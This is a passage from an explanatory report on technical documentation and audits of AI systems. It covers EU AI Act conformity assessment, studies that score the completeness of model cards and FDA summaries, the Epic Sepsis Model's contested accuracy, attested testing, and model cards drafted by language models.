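A medical device usually goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. The notified body follows the procedure in device law and adds several checks from the AI Act. The original Act added an examination of the technical file but not a review of the company's quality management system, a review that some product laws also don't require. The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus would have added the quality review but dropped the checks on the file. Jacobs and colleagues objected that assessors need both. Inspecting a model once doesn't show how its maker will respond when performance drifts, and reviewing procedures doesn't show whether the model works. The audit of Waymo's safety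 case programme had the second limitation. The final text requires both the examination of the file and the quality review.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can read the file at any time. For a medical device, this is normally the authority that enforces device law. Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents are not enough. Source code reveals little about a neural network without the weights. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but the authorities' general powers over products probably extend to them.

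Providers risk a fine if they give authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This gives them an incentive to be accurate as well as complete, which voluntary model cards don't provide.

### When the file is not enough

The notified body does not have to take the file's word for anything. Annex VII gives it a series of further steps:

1. It can have full access to the training, validation and test datasets, where it needs them.
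2. It can make the provider supply more evidence or run more tests.
3. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, and must give reasons.
5. It can refuse certification. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again.

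Suppose that, according to the sepsis alarm's file, the alarm caught 3,400 of 4,000 cases, or 85%. The assessor compares the lists of training and test patients and finds that 1,200 of the cases came from people who were also in the training data. The alarm caught 1,180 of those cases and 2,220 of the other 2,800, or 79%. The assessor could then demand a new test on patients from a different hospital.

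The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum catch rate, so the maker might be able to justify 79%. But it would have to correct the 85% figure in the file and in the instructions for use, and a hospital whose contract required 80% would learn that the alarm did not meet that requirement.

Putting access to the model near the end of the list protects trade secrets and does little harm if the assessor mainly wants error rates. But an assessor who suspected the developer of swapping the model's answers, as in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, would want access early and might struggle to show that every other reasonable means had failed.

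After approving the quality management system, the notified body must carry out periodic audits. It can visit the premises where the company develops the AI system and retest the system. But Jacobs and colleagues caution that passing a conformity assessment doesn't protect a company from product liability, and often doesn't prove that the product meets every mandatory safety requirement.

### The Omnibus dates and the missing standards

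The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it moves the date for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on sale are also exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements. The only exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A sepsis alarm that reaches a private hospital in July 2028 might never need an Annex IV file, though it would still need the technical file required by medical device law. The exemption spares companies from documenting old decisions that nobody recorded, but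 it also gives them a reason not to improve a mediocre model, since a major improvement would make the high-risk requirements apply.

The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were late. These are European standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Without them, "appropriate accuracy" and "sufficiently representative" have no agreed technical meaning, and item 7 of the file becomes a long description of the company's own solutions. The German engineering association VDE describes a draft standard for assessors, prEN 18285, which would specify the types of evidence they need for each requirement.

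The Commission originally wanted the new deadlines to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Paul, Weiss notes that the duties will therefore start whether or not the standards exist. Companies now have a date to plan for, but if the standards are late again, they would face a deadline without them, as they did in early 2026. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together.

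### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must prepare a separate set of documents. The Omnibus did not change these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

The fuller document, under Annex XI, is for authorities. It covers the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use, and the provider must give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or a national authority on request. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm must also describe their evaluations and adversarial tests.

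Companies that build products on the model get a shorter document, under Annex XII. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex lists what the document covers, including the tools needed to integrate the model, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex doesn't require test results. The maker of the device that drafts radiology reports would therefore learn roughly where the model's data came from, but would have to run tests to find out how often it reports a fracture that isn't there.

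If a market surveillance authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it request that information from the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This is firmer than the FDA's idea of a master file, which suppliers could decline to submit.

The Omnibus also spelled out what happens when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to triage emergency patients. The second company becomes the provider and has to write the file. The first must give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow it access for testing. But the first company has none of these duties if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.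 Many suppliers will presumably add that statement to their terms, and a company that adapts such a system anyway will have large gaps in its file.

### Cost, duplication and the shortage of assessors

The European Union conceded in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Software can help manage the paperwork, but published prices for the compliance-assessment tools that Yang and colleagues list range from $799 a month to $170,000 a year, excluding staff time. To ease the burden, legislators allowed small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified form, an option the Omnibus extended to slightly larger companies. The Commission has to write the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

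The form may save less than companies hope. It shortens the writing, but a developer that never tested its alarm on maternity patients would still have to run the test, and a notified body could still demand more evidence if it found a short answer inadequate. But a careful maker of a safety-critical product would already keep most of the information that Annex IV requires, so the extra cost should fall most heavily on companies that have been keeping poor records.

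Device makers complain more about duplication, since device law already requires a technical file, risk management and monitoring after sale. Speakers at a conference of regulatory specialists in Barcelona called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in health care, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. Machinery makers won that argument when the Omnibus moved their products to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A, where the AI Act applies directly.

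The EU replies that the AI Act covers risks that product laws were not written for, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and that companies can build the extra work into their existing systems. Besides the single file, the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines on avoiding duplication by 1 August 2027. The Commission must also adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well. Device makers therefore won't know exactly which duties overlap until about a year before the deadline. Their complaint seems strongest on risk management, where a second set of procedures would add little. It seems weakest on data, because device law is much less specific there.

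There may also be too few assessors. EU states have been slow to set up the system for designating notified bodies under the AI Act. A body must also specify which technologies it wants to assess, such as image analysis or generative AI. The Omnibus lets a notified body that already works under device law assess AI if the checks for its existing designation covered its independence and competence. The body can also use a single application for both laws where device law provides for one.

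Such a body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus is unclear about how long the body's temporary power lasts. Its preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it half a year before device makers have to comply. The article gives only a deadline for applying. If the preamble's reading prevails, a notified body still waiting for a decision in August 2028 couldn't assess the sepsis alarm's file.

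## How complete published documentation is

A notified body can demand items that are missing from a technical file, but hospitals, patients and outside researchers have to rely on what companies and regulators publish. Several teams have measured how complete this published documentation is by listing the items a document should contain and counting how many are present. Most of the scores are low, but few are directly comparable because they depend heavily on what each team counted.

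### Public summaries of FDA-reviewed devices

The FDA's public summaries are the easiest documents to study because there are so many of them. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 review of 692 AI devices by Muralidharan and colleagues. Only 3.6% of the validation datasets came with a racial or ethnic breakdown. Patients' ages were missing from 81.6% of the reports, and socioeconomic information was missing from 99.1%.

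*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (Mehta, Komanduri and colleagues, 2025) scored 1,012 summaries of devices that the FDA authorised up to December 2024 on 17 categories of information about how the company developed the model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries did not report a clinical study, and more than half did not report any measure of performance, so a reader could not learn from them how many cases the device catches or misses. A separate study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices up to August 2024 and had similar results. According to Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 55.9% of them had public data on clinical performance when the FDA cleared them.

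All of these devices predate the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which includes an example model card. Salih and colleagues included summaries from 2025, but they asked different questions. They searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for words such as "bias" and "traceability", set aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence, and scored the other 519 on six principles of trustworthy AI, without counting passing mentions.

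| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Share of the 519 scored | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of missing data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Tests with users, fit with clinical work | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results by subgroup, steps to reduce bias | 25.0% | 11.8% |
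| Traceability | Origin of the data and model, logs, continuing checks | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Heat maps, highlighted regions of a scan | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| None of the six | | 24.7% | 64.6% |

The last column includes the 586 excluded summaries. The paper's headline figure is that about a quarter of the summaries that passed the first screening had no evidence on any principle. Among all the summaries the team collected, the share was nearly two-thirds. No summary had evidence on all six principles. The low figure for traceability is the most worrying for auditors.

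In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, a review published in February 2026, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues used a more lenient test and got a much better result. They found "specific algorithmic information" for 567 of 1,016 devices (55.8%). But a summary could qualify just by using the words "machine learning" or "deep learning", which gives an auditor almost no information. Another 158 summaries had no AI-specific detail.

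Some of the missing information could be in journal articles instead. One team checked both places for 24 devices that help diagnose or monitor Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Most of these devices measure the volume of parts of the brain. For 12 of the 24, the team found nothing about the training or validation data in either place, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

### Products on sale in Europe

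European regulators publish less, so *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) had to rely on vendors' web pages, open-access papers and entries in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. It scored 14 AI products for radiology, all in a medium-to-high-risk class, on 55 questions each, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

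| Information | Products with at least a partial answer, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What goes into the software and what comes out | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance in different demographic groups | 5 |
| Demographic limits on the product's use | 4 |
| How people labelled the training data | 3 |
| Instruments that produced the training data | 2 |
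| Potential harm from wrong predictions | 1 |
| Monitoring for bias | 0 |

Vendors published performance results much more often than the information needed to interpret them. Ten products had performance figures, but only three had any description of how people labelled the training data. For most of the ten, an outsider therefore couldn't find out what counted as a correct answer during training.

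One researcher did all the scoring and spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website, so some of the blanks may be information the researcher missed. The four products without an open-access paper had the lowest scores, so a high score may mainly show that a company publishes research.

A company can get a low score without breaking the law. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that EU device law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most medical AI. Only four of the 14 products had an entry in EUDAMED, and none of the entries described how the company had designed, developed or tested the software. In three, the field for critical warnings was blank.

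### Models in health-record software

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) did a similar exercise for Epic, a large US vendor of health records software. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items and compared it with Epic's documents for 12 of its models. The median document contained 39% of the items it should have had. The documents generally defined what a model predicts and what clinicians should use it for, but often left out tests at outside hospitals, the uncertainty of the results, the treatment of missing data, and performance by race or sex.

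The 39% figure overstates the shortfall, because the guidelines disagree about what a document should contain. Only 12 of the 220 items appeared in ten or more guidelines, and 77 appeared in just one. A vendor was unlikely to satisfy all 15 guidelines. But outside tests and results by subgroup are ordinary requests.

HTI-1 later required vendors to address many of the same items, but no one seems to have published a new count in 2025. Repeating the count would have been hard because only certain users at a vendor's customer organizations could see the cards.

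### General models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of model cards and covers 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A safety auditor would probably read the limitations and evaluation sections first.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the same site. More than 90% mentioned evaluation metrics, model architecture and computing requirements. This is weak evidence that evaluation sections have improved, because a brief mention of metrics could count and the 100 selected cards may not resemble the 32,111. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Together, the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so an auditor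 would struggle to compare the same information across cards.

Mamirov and colleagues then scored 50 models automatically, for less than $3 in total. Software searched the web for each item on a weighted list, and three language models judged by majority vote whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. Tests for deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety were each worth four points per model, or 200 points across all 50. The developers lost 148 points (74%) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety. The paper gives no figures for how often the language models agreed with human readers.

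*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their licensed data to how often they enforce their usage rules. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4%, and the companies could then respond. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies did worst on the data, computing power and other resources behind their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, and such overlap was the fault in the lung scan example.

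Open-weight models are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable releases and found that none supplied the full data recipe.

The index and the atlas came out in the same month but disagree sharply about xAI. The company has one of the two lowest scores in the index, but the atlas puts it among the leading providers, at about 80%. This is partly because the index assessed Grok 3, while the atlas reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1, and partly because the atlas gives 45% of its weight to critical risks and safety evaluation and only 15% to data. Even so, 80% looks generous, because in September 2026 *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) described Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

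Campsie and colleagues also collected 22 model and system cards, containing about 476,000 words in total. They still found the models hard to compare, and even a 30,000-word card can lack a figure that a buyer needs.

### What a score leaves out

A blank in a public document can mean at least three things: the company never did the work, it put the results in a confidential file, or it published them somewhere the researchers did not look.

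Wan and colleagues inadvertently measured how often searchers miss published information. For six companies that had not submitted their own reports, both the research team and an AI agent searched for public information. On average, the agent found more than the team on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found more on eight. The scoring used both sets of findings. Most other studies had no second search of this kind, so some of the information they recorded as missing was probably public.

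Confidential files are harder to account for. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only public summaries and that missing evidence doesn't prove non-compliance. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* provides limited evidence of how much companies withhold. Three medical AI tools scored 67%, 67% and 59% on an earlier version of Fehr and colleagues' questionnaire, and business constraints were among the main obstacles to higher scores. The companies therefore probably had some of the missing answers but chose not to share them.

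Total scores also usually give trivial and vital items the same weight. In the transparency index, a company earns one point for disclosing its water use and one for disclosing the overlap between its training and test data. Suppose two makers of sepsis alarms each fill in a form with 17 items. The first answers 15 (88%) but leaves out the definition of a sepsis case and the number of cases in the test. The second answers only nine (53%) but includes those two. Readers can interpret only the second maker's catch rate, even though the first maker has the higher score.

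Weights can help, but the right ones depend on the product. The atlas gives five points to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is sensible for a chatbot but irrelevant to software that outlines tumours. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, a study of products approved in Japan, avoids this problem by recording whether each item is present without calculating a total. This approach is worth copying because it lets a hospital look up the items that matter to it, such as results by age.

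None of these scores measures whether the answers are true. A developer can raise its score by inventing an answer and, depending on the scorer's rules, may earn nothing for admitting a gap. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their FDA summaries and found a clear discrepancy for about one in eight.

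### Whether binding rules produce fuller documents

Developers would presumably write more documentation if the law required it, but hardly anyone has measured this. Nearly all the available before-and-after figures are for voluntary measures.

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary principles for good machine-learning practice. Mehta and colleagues found that the average summary scored 0.88 points higher afterwards on a 17-point scale (95% interval 0.54 to 1.23), a gain of about five percentage points. The principles may not have caused the gain, since the devices were also changing. Salih and colleagues found no overall improvement between 2021 and 2025 in the share of summaries with evidence on at least three of the six principles they assessed. Reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5% of the summaries they scored, but reporting on usability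 fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

Direct pressure on companies seems to have worked better, at least for a while. The first transparency index, in October 2023, scored companies on 100 indicators using public information, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The two editions covered different sets of companies, but every company that appeared in both published something new.

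The fall to 41 in 2025 is much less informative because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some of the tests harder. They also added companies that had never taken part, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. Some companies did become more secretive, however. Disclosure is voluntary, and AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024, did not do so in 2025.

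There is less evidence on how binding rules affect documentation. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher in the 2025 index than those that had not, but companies that sign such codes may already be more open. The researchers also chose the models in May 2025, three months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The count of Epic's documents predates the HTI-1 rule, and there is no later count to compare it with.

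The FDA's summaries are an intermediate case, because the law provides for the document but the agency only recommends most of its AI-specific contents. One of the dementia study's researchers said it was unknown whether anyone had enforced the recommended practices, according to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*. The average of 3.3 out of 17 suggests that requiring a document achieves little unless the rule also specifies what it must contain.

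Annex IV of the AI Act does name them, but the technical file is confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks how 13 organisations report on the effects of their models, warns that new laws and voluntary commitments both increasingly favour private disclosure. The AI Act could therefore produce much fuller files without changing any of the public scores. Notified bodies are best placed to find out whether the files improve. If each one recorded which Annex IV items were missing when it first received a file, and published the totals without naming the companies, outsiders could see whether files became more complete after August 2028.

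## Checking a document against the system it describes

Lu and colleagues counted the items in Epic's documents, and other researchers have tested one of the documented models, the Epic Sepsis Model, on patients. Epic released it in 2018 as part of its health-record software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It does the same job as the hypothetical sepsis alarm. Several times an hour, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

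### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model in an information sheet. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The range came from three sites, and Epic published it on a website only its customers can open, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

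In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. The results at a threshold of 6 were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

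The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between claimed and measured accuracy. Epic developed its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between departments and hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and ignored alarms that came after a clinician had acted.

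A later study measured how much the timing mattered, using scores the model had already given to 77,000 adults at the same hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An accurate document could contain any of these figures, but only the last one shows whether the model can warn doctors about sepsis they don't already suspect. Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributed the disagreement to the definition and timing of sepsis.

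Epic replied that the 2021 researchers had picked a low threshold, better suited to a rapid response team than to ward staff, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on. But Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that their threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Michigan used it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alarms without changing the AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the patients.

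Epic had a better argument about the 183 patients the model flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. Earlier treatment might have saved some of them, though the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alarms for each of the 183. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported Epic's claim that customers had "complete transparency" because their administrators could read the full formula and find accuracy figures and training details on Epic's customer website. A customer could probably have learned how Epic defined sepsis, but would still have needed a test to find out how much the definition mattered.

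In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time was consistent with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. The only source the study cites for Epic's figure is a video meeting with two people from the company, which nobody else can look up. False alarms were still common. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

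### Five faults and the checks that catch them

| Fault | Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | Run the model on local patients without showing staff the scores, and break the results down by group | The running model and local records |
| Different outcome definition | Recalculate the accuracy under other definitions | Stored scores and patient records |
| Different model version | Compare the version in the test report with the one in use | An identifier for each |
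| Selective reporting | Compare the published results with a log of every test | The developer's internal records |
| Plain error | Recalculate the totals and percentages | The raw counts |

A change in patient population can greatly affect a model's performance. Patel and colleagues report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the first version at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The patient population at a single hospital can also change. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

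The mix of patients in a test can also make a model look better than it is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and it is easy to score a patient with a sprained ankle, for example, below one with sepsis.

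Those figures use the definition of sepsis that the model was trained to predict. The AUC rose to 0.94 when Dutta and colleagues switched to the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, and fell to 0.85 when they used the one for public health surveillance. The number of cases among the same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A vendor that chose its definition after seeing the results could advertise the 0.94. An auditor who has the stored scores can do this check without running the model again.

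A hospital could easily read a report on one version of this product while running the other. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version, which did worse than the second at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. Two hospitals that both run the second version may also have different models, because each can retrain it. The four sites needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch 60% of cases, so a hospital that copied its threshold from another's report could get far too many alarms or far too few.

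Selective reporting is harder to catch because every published number may be true. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the second version of the sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for every true one when it was judged once per stay, on the patient's highest relevant score. When it was judged on its hour-by-hour predictions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience, since they have to deal with alarms as they come, but a developer could publish only the per-stay figures.

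An outsider with the scores can redo that calculation but not a test the developer ran and never mentioned, so the auditor needs the log, and preferably a test plan dated before the first entry. Comparing a vendor's claims with independent results can only hint at selective reporting. Epic's figures were higher than the independent average for all five models that Patel and colleagues pooled, and for three the gap was too large to put down to chance. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would models that fitted their development data too closely.

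Good studies can also contain simple errors. In their text, Wong and colleagues report 7,401 visits with sepsis and 221,695 without, which add up to about 2,000 more than the study's total. Their figures for the four sites do add up, and give 219,690 visits without sepsis, so this is probably a slip in the text that didn't affect the AUCs. Readers can find it only because the study reports counts as well as percentages.

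### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send a system queries and read its answers. They give several reasons:

- Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. With the model's internals, they can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, and so find failures much faster than by trial and error.
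- Queries to a finished product test all its parts together. A filter may hide what the model behind it would do.
- A little extra training can bring out abilities that a developer suppressed but did not remove. Auditors can't do this extra training through queries.
- Development records, such as code, data and internal test results, show auditors where to look and help them explain what they find.

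The sepsis model shows what each kind of access adds. The Michigan researchers needed only scores and patient records to find that the model performed badly. An auditor with the formula could see that the model used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues suspect was one cause of the poor performance. The training details include the definition of sepsis, which explains why Epic's figure was higher. A hospital that only wants to know how many cases an alarm misses usually doesn't need the internals, as Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggested.

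Developers have good reasons to resist wider access. A competitor could learn trade secrets from an auditor, and someone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without safeguards. Training records may also contain patients' private information. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. Auditors could run their tools on the model through a controlled interface without being able to copy it, work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or sign contracts with penalties for leaks, as financial auditors do.

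These protections seem adequate for a sepsis alarm. For the most powerful models, a contract is weaker protection, because a penalty doesn't recover stolen weights. If the developer operates the controlled interface, the auditor also has to trust that the answers came from the right model.

### Tying a document to a system

A version number is the simplest link between a document and a system, but somebody can forget to change it. A hash of the model's files is safer, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The hash has to cover the weights, the threshold and the code that prepares the data, because changing any of them can change the alarms. A hash can show that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. Every hospital that retrained Epic's second version would have a different hash and, strictly speaking, would need its own card.

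A digital signature shows who issued a test result and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the test took place. To show that it did, a developer can use hardware-backed attestation, in which a processor runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of what it ran. The signing key is built into the chip, so the developer can't easily forge the statement.

An AI bill of materials lists a product's components, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with the version and supplier of each. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest linking it to the product's card and recording hashes or signatures each time data changes hands. A hospital could then search its bills of materials for every product that used a faulty dataset. The standards for recording where data came from are still unfinished, and a hospital can't use the list to trace a component that the supplier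 left out.

For the hypothetical sepsis alarm, an attested test could work like this:

1. The hospital and the company agree on a test plan, including the definition of sepsis and the latest time at which a warning counts. They publish its hash.
2. The company encrypts the alarm, with its weights, data preparation code and threshold, so that only the protected area of the processor can open it. The hospital does the same with its patient records.
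3. The processor computes a hash of the alarm, the records and the scoring program, then runs the test. The alarm catches 3,400 of 4,000 cases.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the three hashes, the result and a random number that the hospital has just supplied. The random number prevents the company from passing off an old statement as a new one.
5. The company puts the 85% on the alarm's card and attaches the statement.
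6. A reader's software checks the signature and compares the alarm's hash with that of the alarm on the ward.

The company doesn't share its model weights with the hospital or receive any patient data, which removes much of the objection to outside testing. The statement would also show whether a developer had tested one model and sold another.

The signed statement can't prove that the test was the right one. If Epic had run its original evaluation this way, it would have had a valid signature on an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, even though the evaluation used billing codes to define sepsis. The statement also doesn't show whether the labels were correct, whether some of the patients were also in the training data, or whether the company had already run the test many times and thrown away the results. A public log that nobody can delete from would expose discarded runs, but only runs on the attested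 system. The hardware can also fail, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of processors like these.

### Cards written by language models

Attested results could go onto a card automatically, but most of a card is prose, which companies are slow to update. Language models could write that prose for them. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them write cards from research papers about 2,541 AI models and datasets. AI judges rated a sample of the cards from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the sources. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 4.5 on model cards but left out 21% of the fields that a reference card had filled in. On dataset cards, it averaged 4.3 and left out 30%. GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.3 on model cards but left out 78% of the fields.

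These scores are ratings, and the study doesn't report what share of the statements was false. A card can score well on average and still contain a serious invention. MetaGAI's model cards have eight fields, so a card with seven fields rated 5 and one rated 1, for "major hallucinations", would average 4.5. Language models also wrote the reference cards. If a reference card contained an invented answer, a writer that correctly left that field blank would lose marks for completeness.

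*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in model cards. It first searches a model's paper and web page for each item. If a field is still empty, it writes an answer based on the cards of similar models. It is supposed to do this only for properties that similar models are likely to share, such as intended uses and limitations, and never for facts specific to one model, such as its developer. Yet in the paper's own example, the system filled in the model's licence this way. That answer may well be correct, but the evidence for it comes from other models.

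Borrowing text from similar products' cards is more dangerous for a medical product. If the cards for three similar sepsis alarms list the limitation "not tested on children", the system might add it to the card for a fourth, even if that alarm's developers tested it on children or it has a quite different weakness. The card would then look complete, with no blank field to prompt an auditor to ask about the alarm's limitations.

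AdaQE-CG doesn't report an error rate either, but two groups of students compared its cards with human-annotated ones and rated the human-annotated cards higher on all five measures, including accuracy and faithfulness. On dataset cards, however, both AI judges ranked AdaQE-CG first on every measure. A company that relied on AI judges could therefore conclude that its automatic cards were better than human ones when readers would find them worse. Both studies used small or inexpensive models from 2025, and the best current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

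Automatic cards can keep up with the product. Suppose a company updates its alarm every week and its staff rewrite the card every 13 weeks. The card describes an old version for 12 of those weeks. Software could rewrite it every week, but if the card has 50 statements and 2% are false, each edition would contain about one false statement. Readers can see from the date that a card may be outdated, but nothing on the card shows them which sentence is invented.

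Companies can get most of the benefit of automating documentation without much of the risk by dividing the work. Ordinary software can copy version numbers, hashes and test results from the records, much as Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose. A language model can draft the descriptions, as long as it attaches the source passage for each statement and leaves the field blank if it finds none. A named person should then approve the draft. *MetaGAI*, by Zhang and colleagues, similarly advises treating generated cards as preliminary and subject to human oversight. The attached passages also make an audit quicker. An auditor who checks 50 randomly chosen statements against their sources and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the statements are unsupported.

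## Whether documentation helps people find problems

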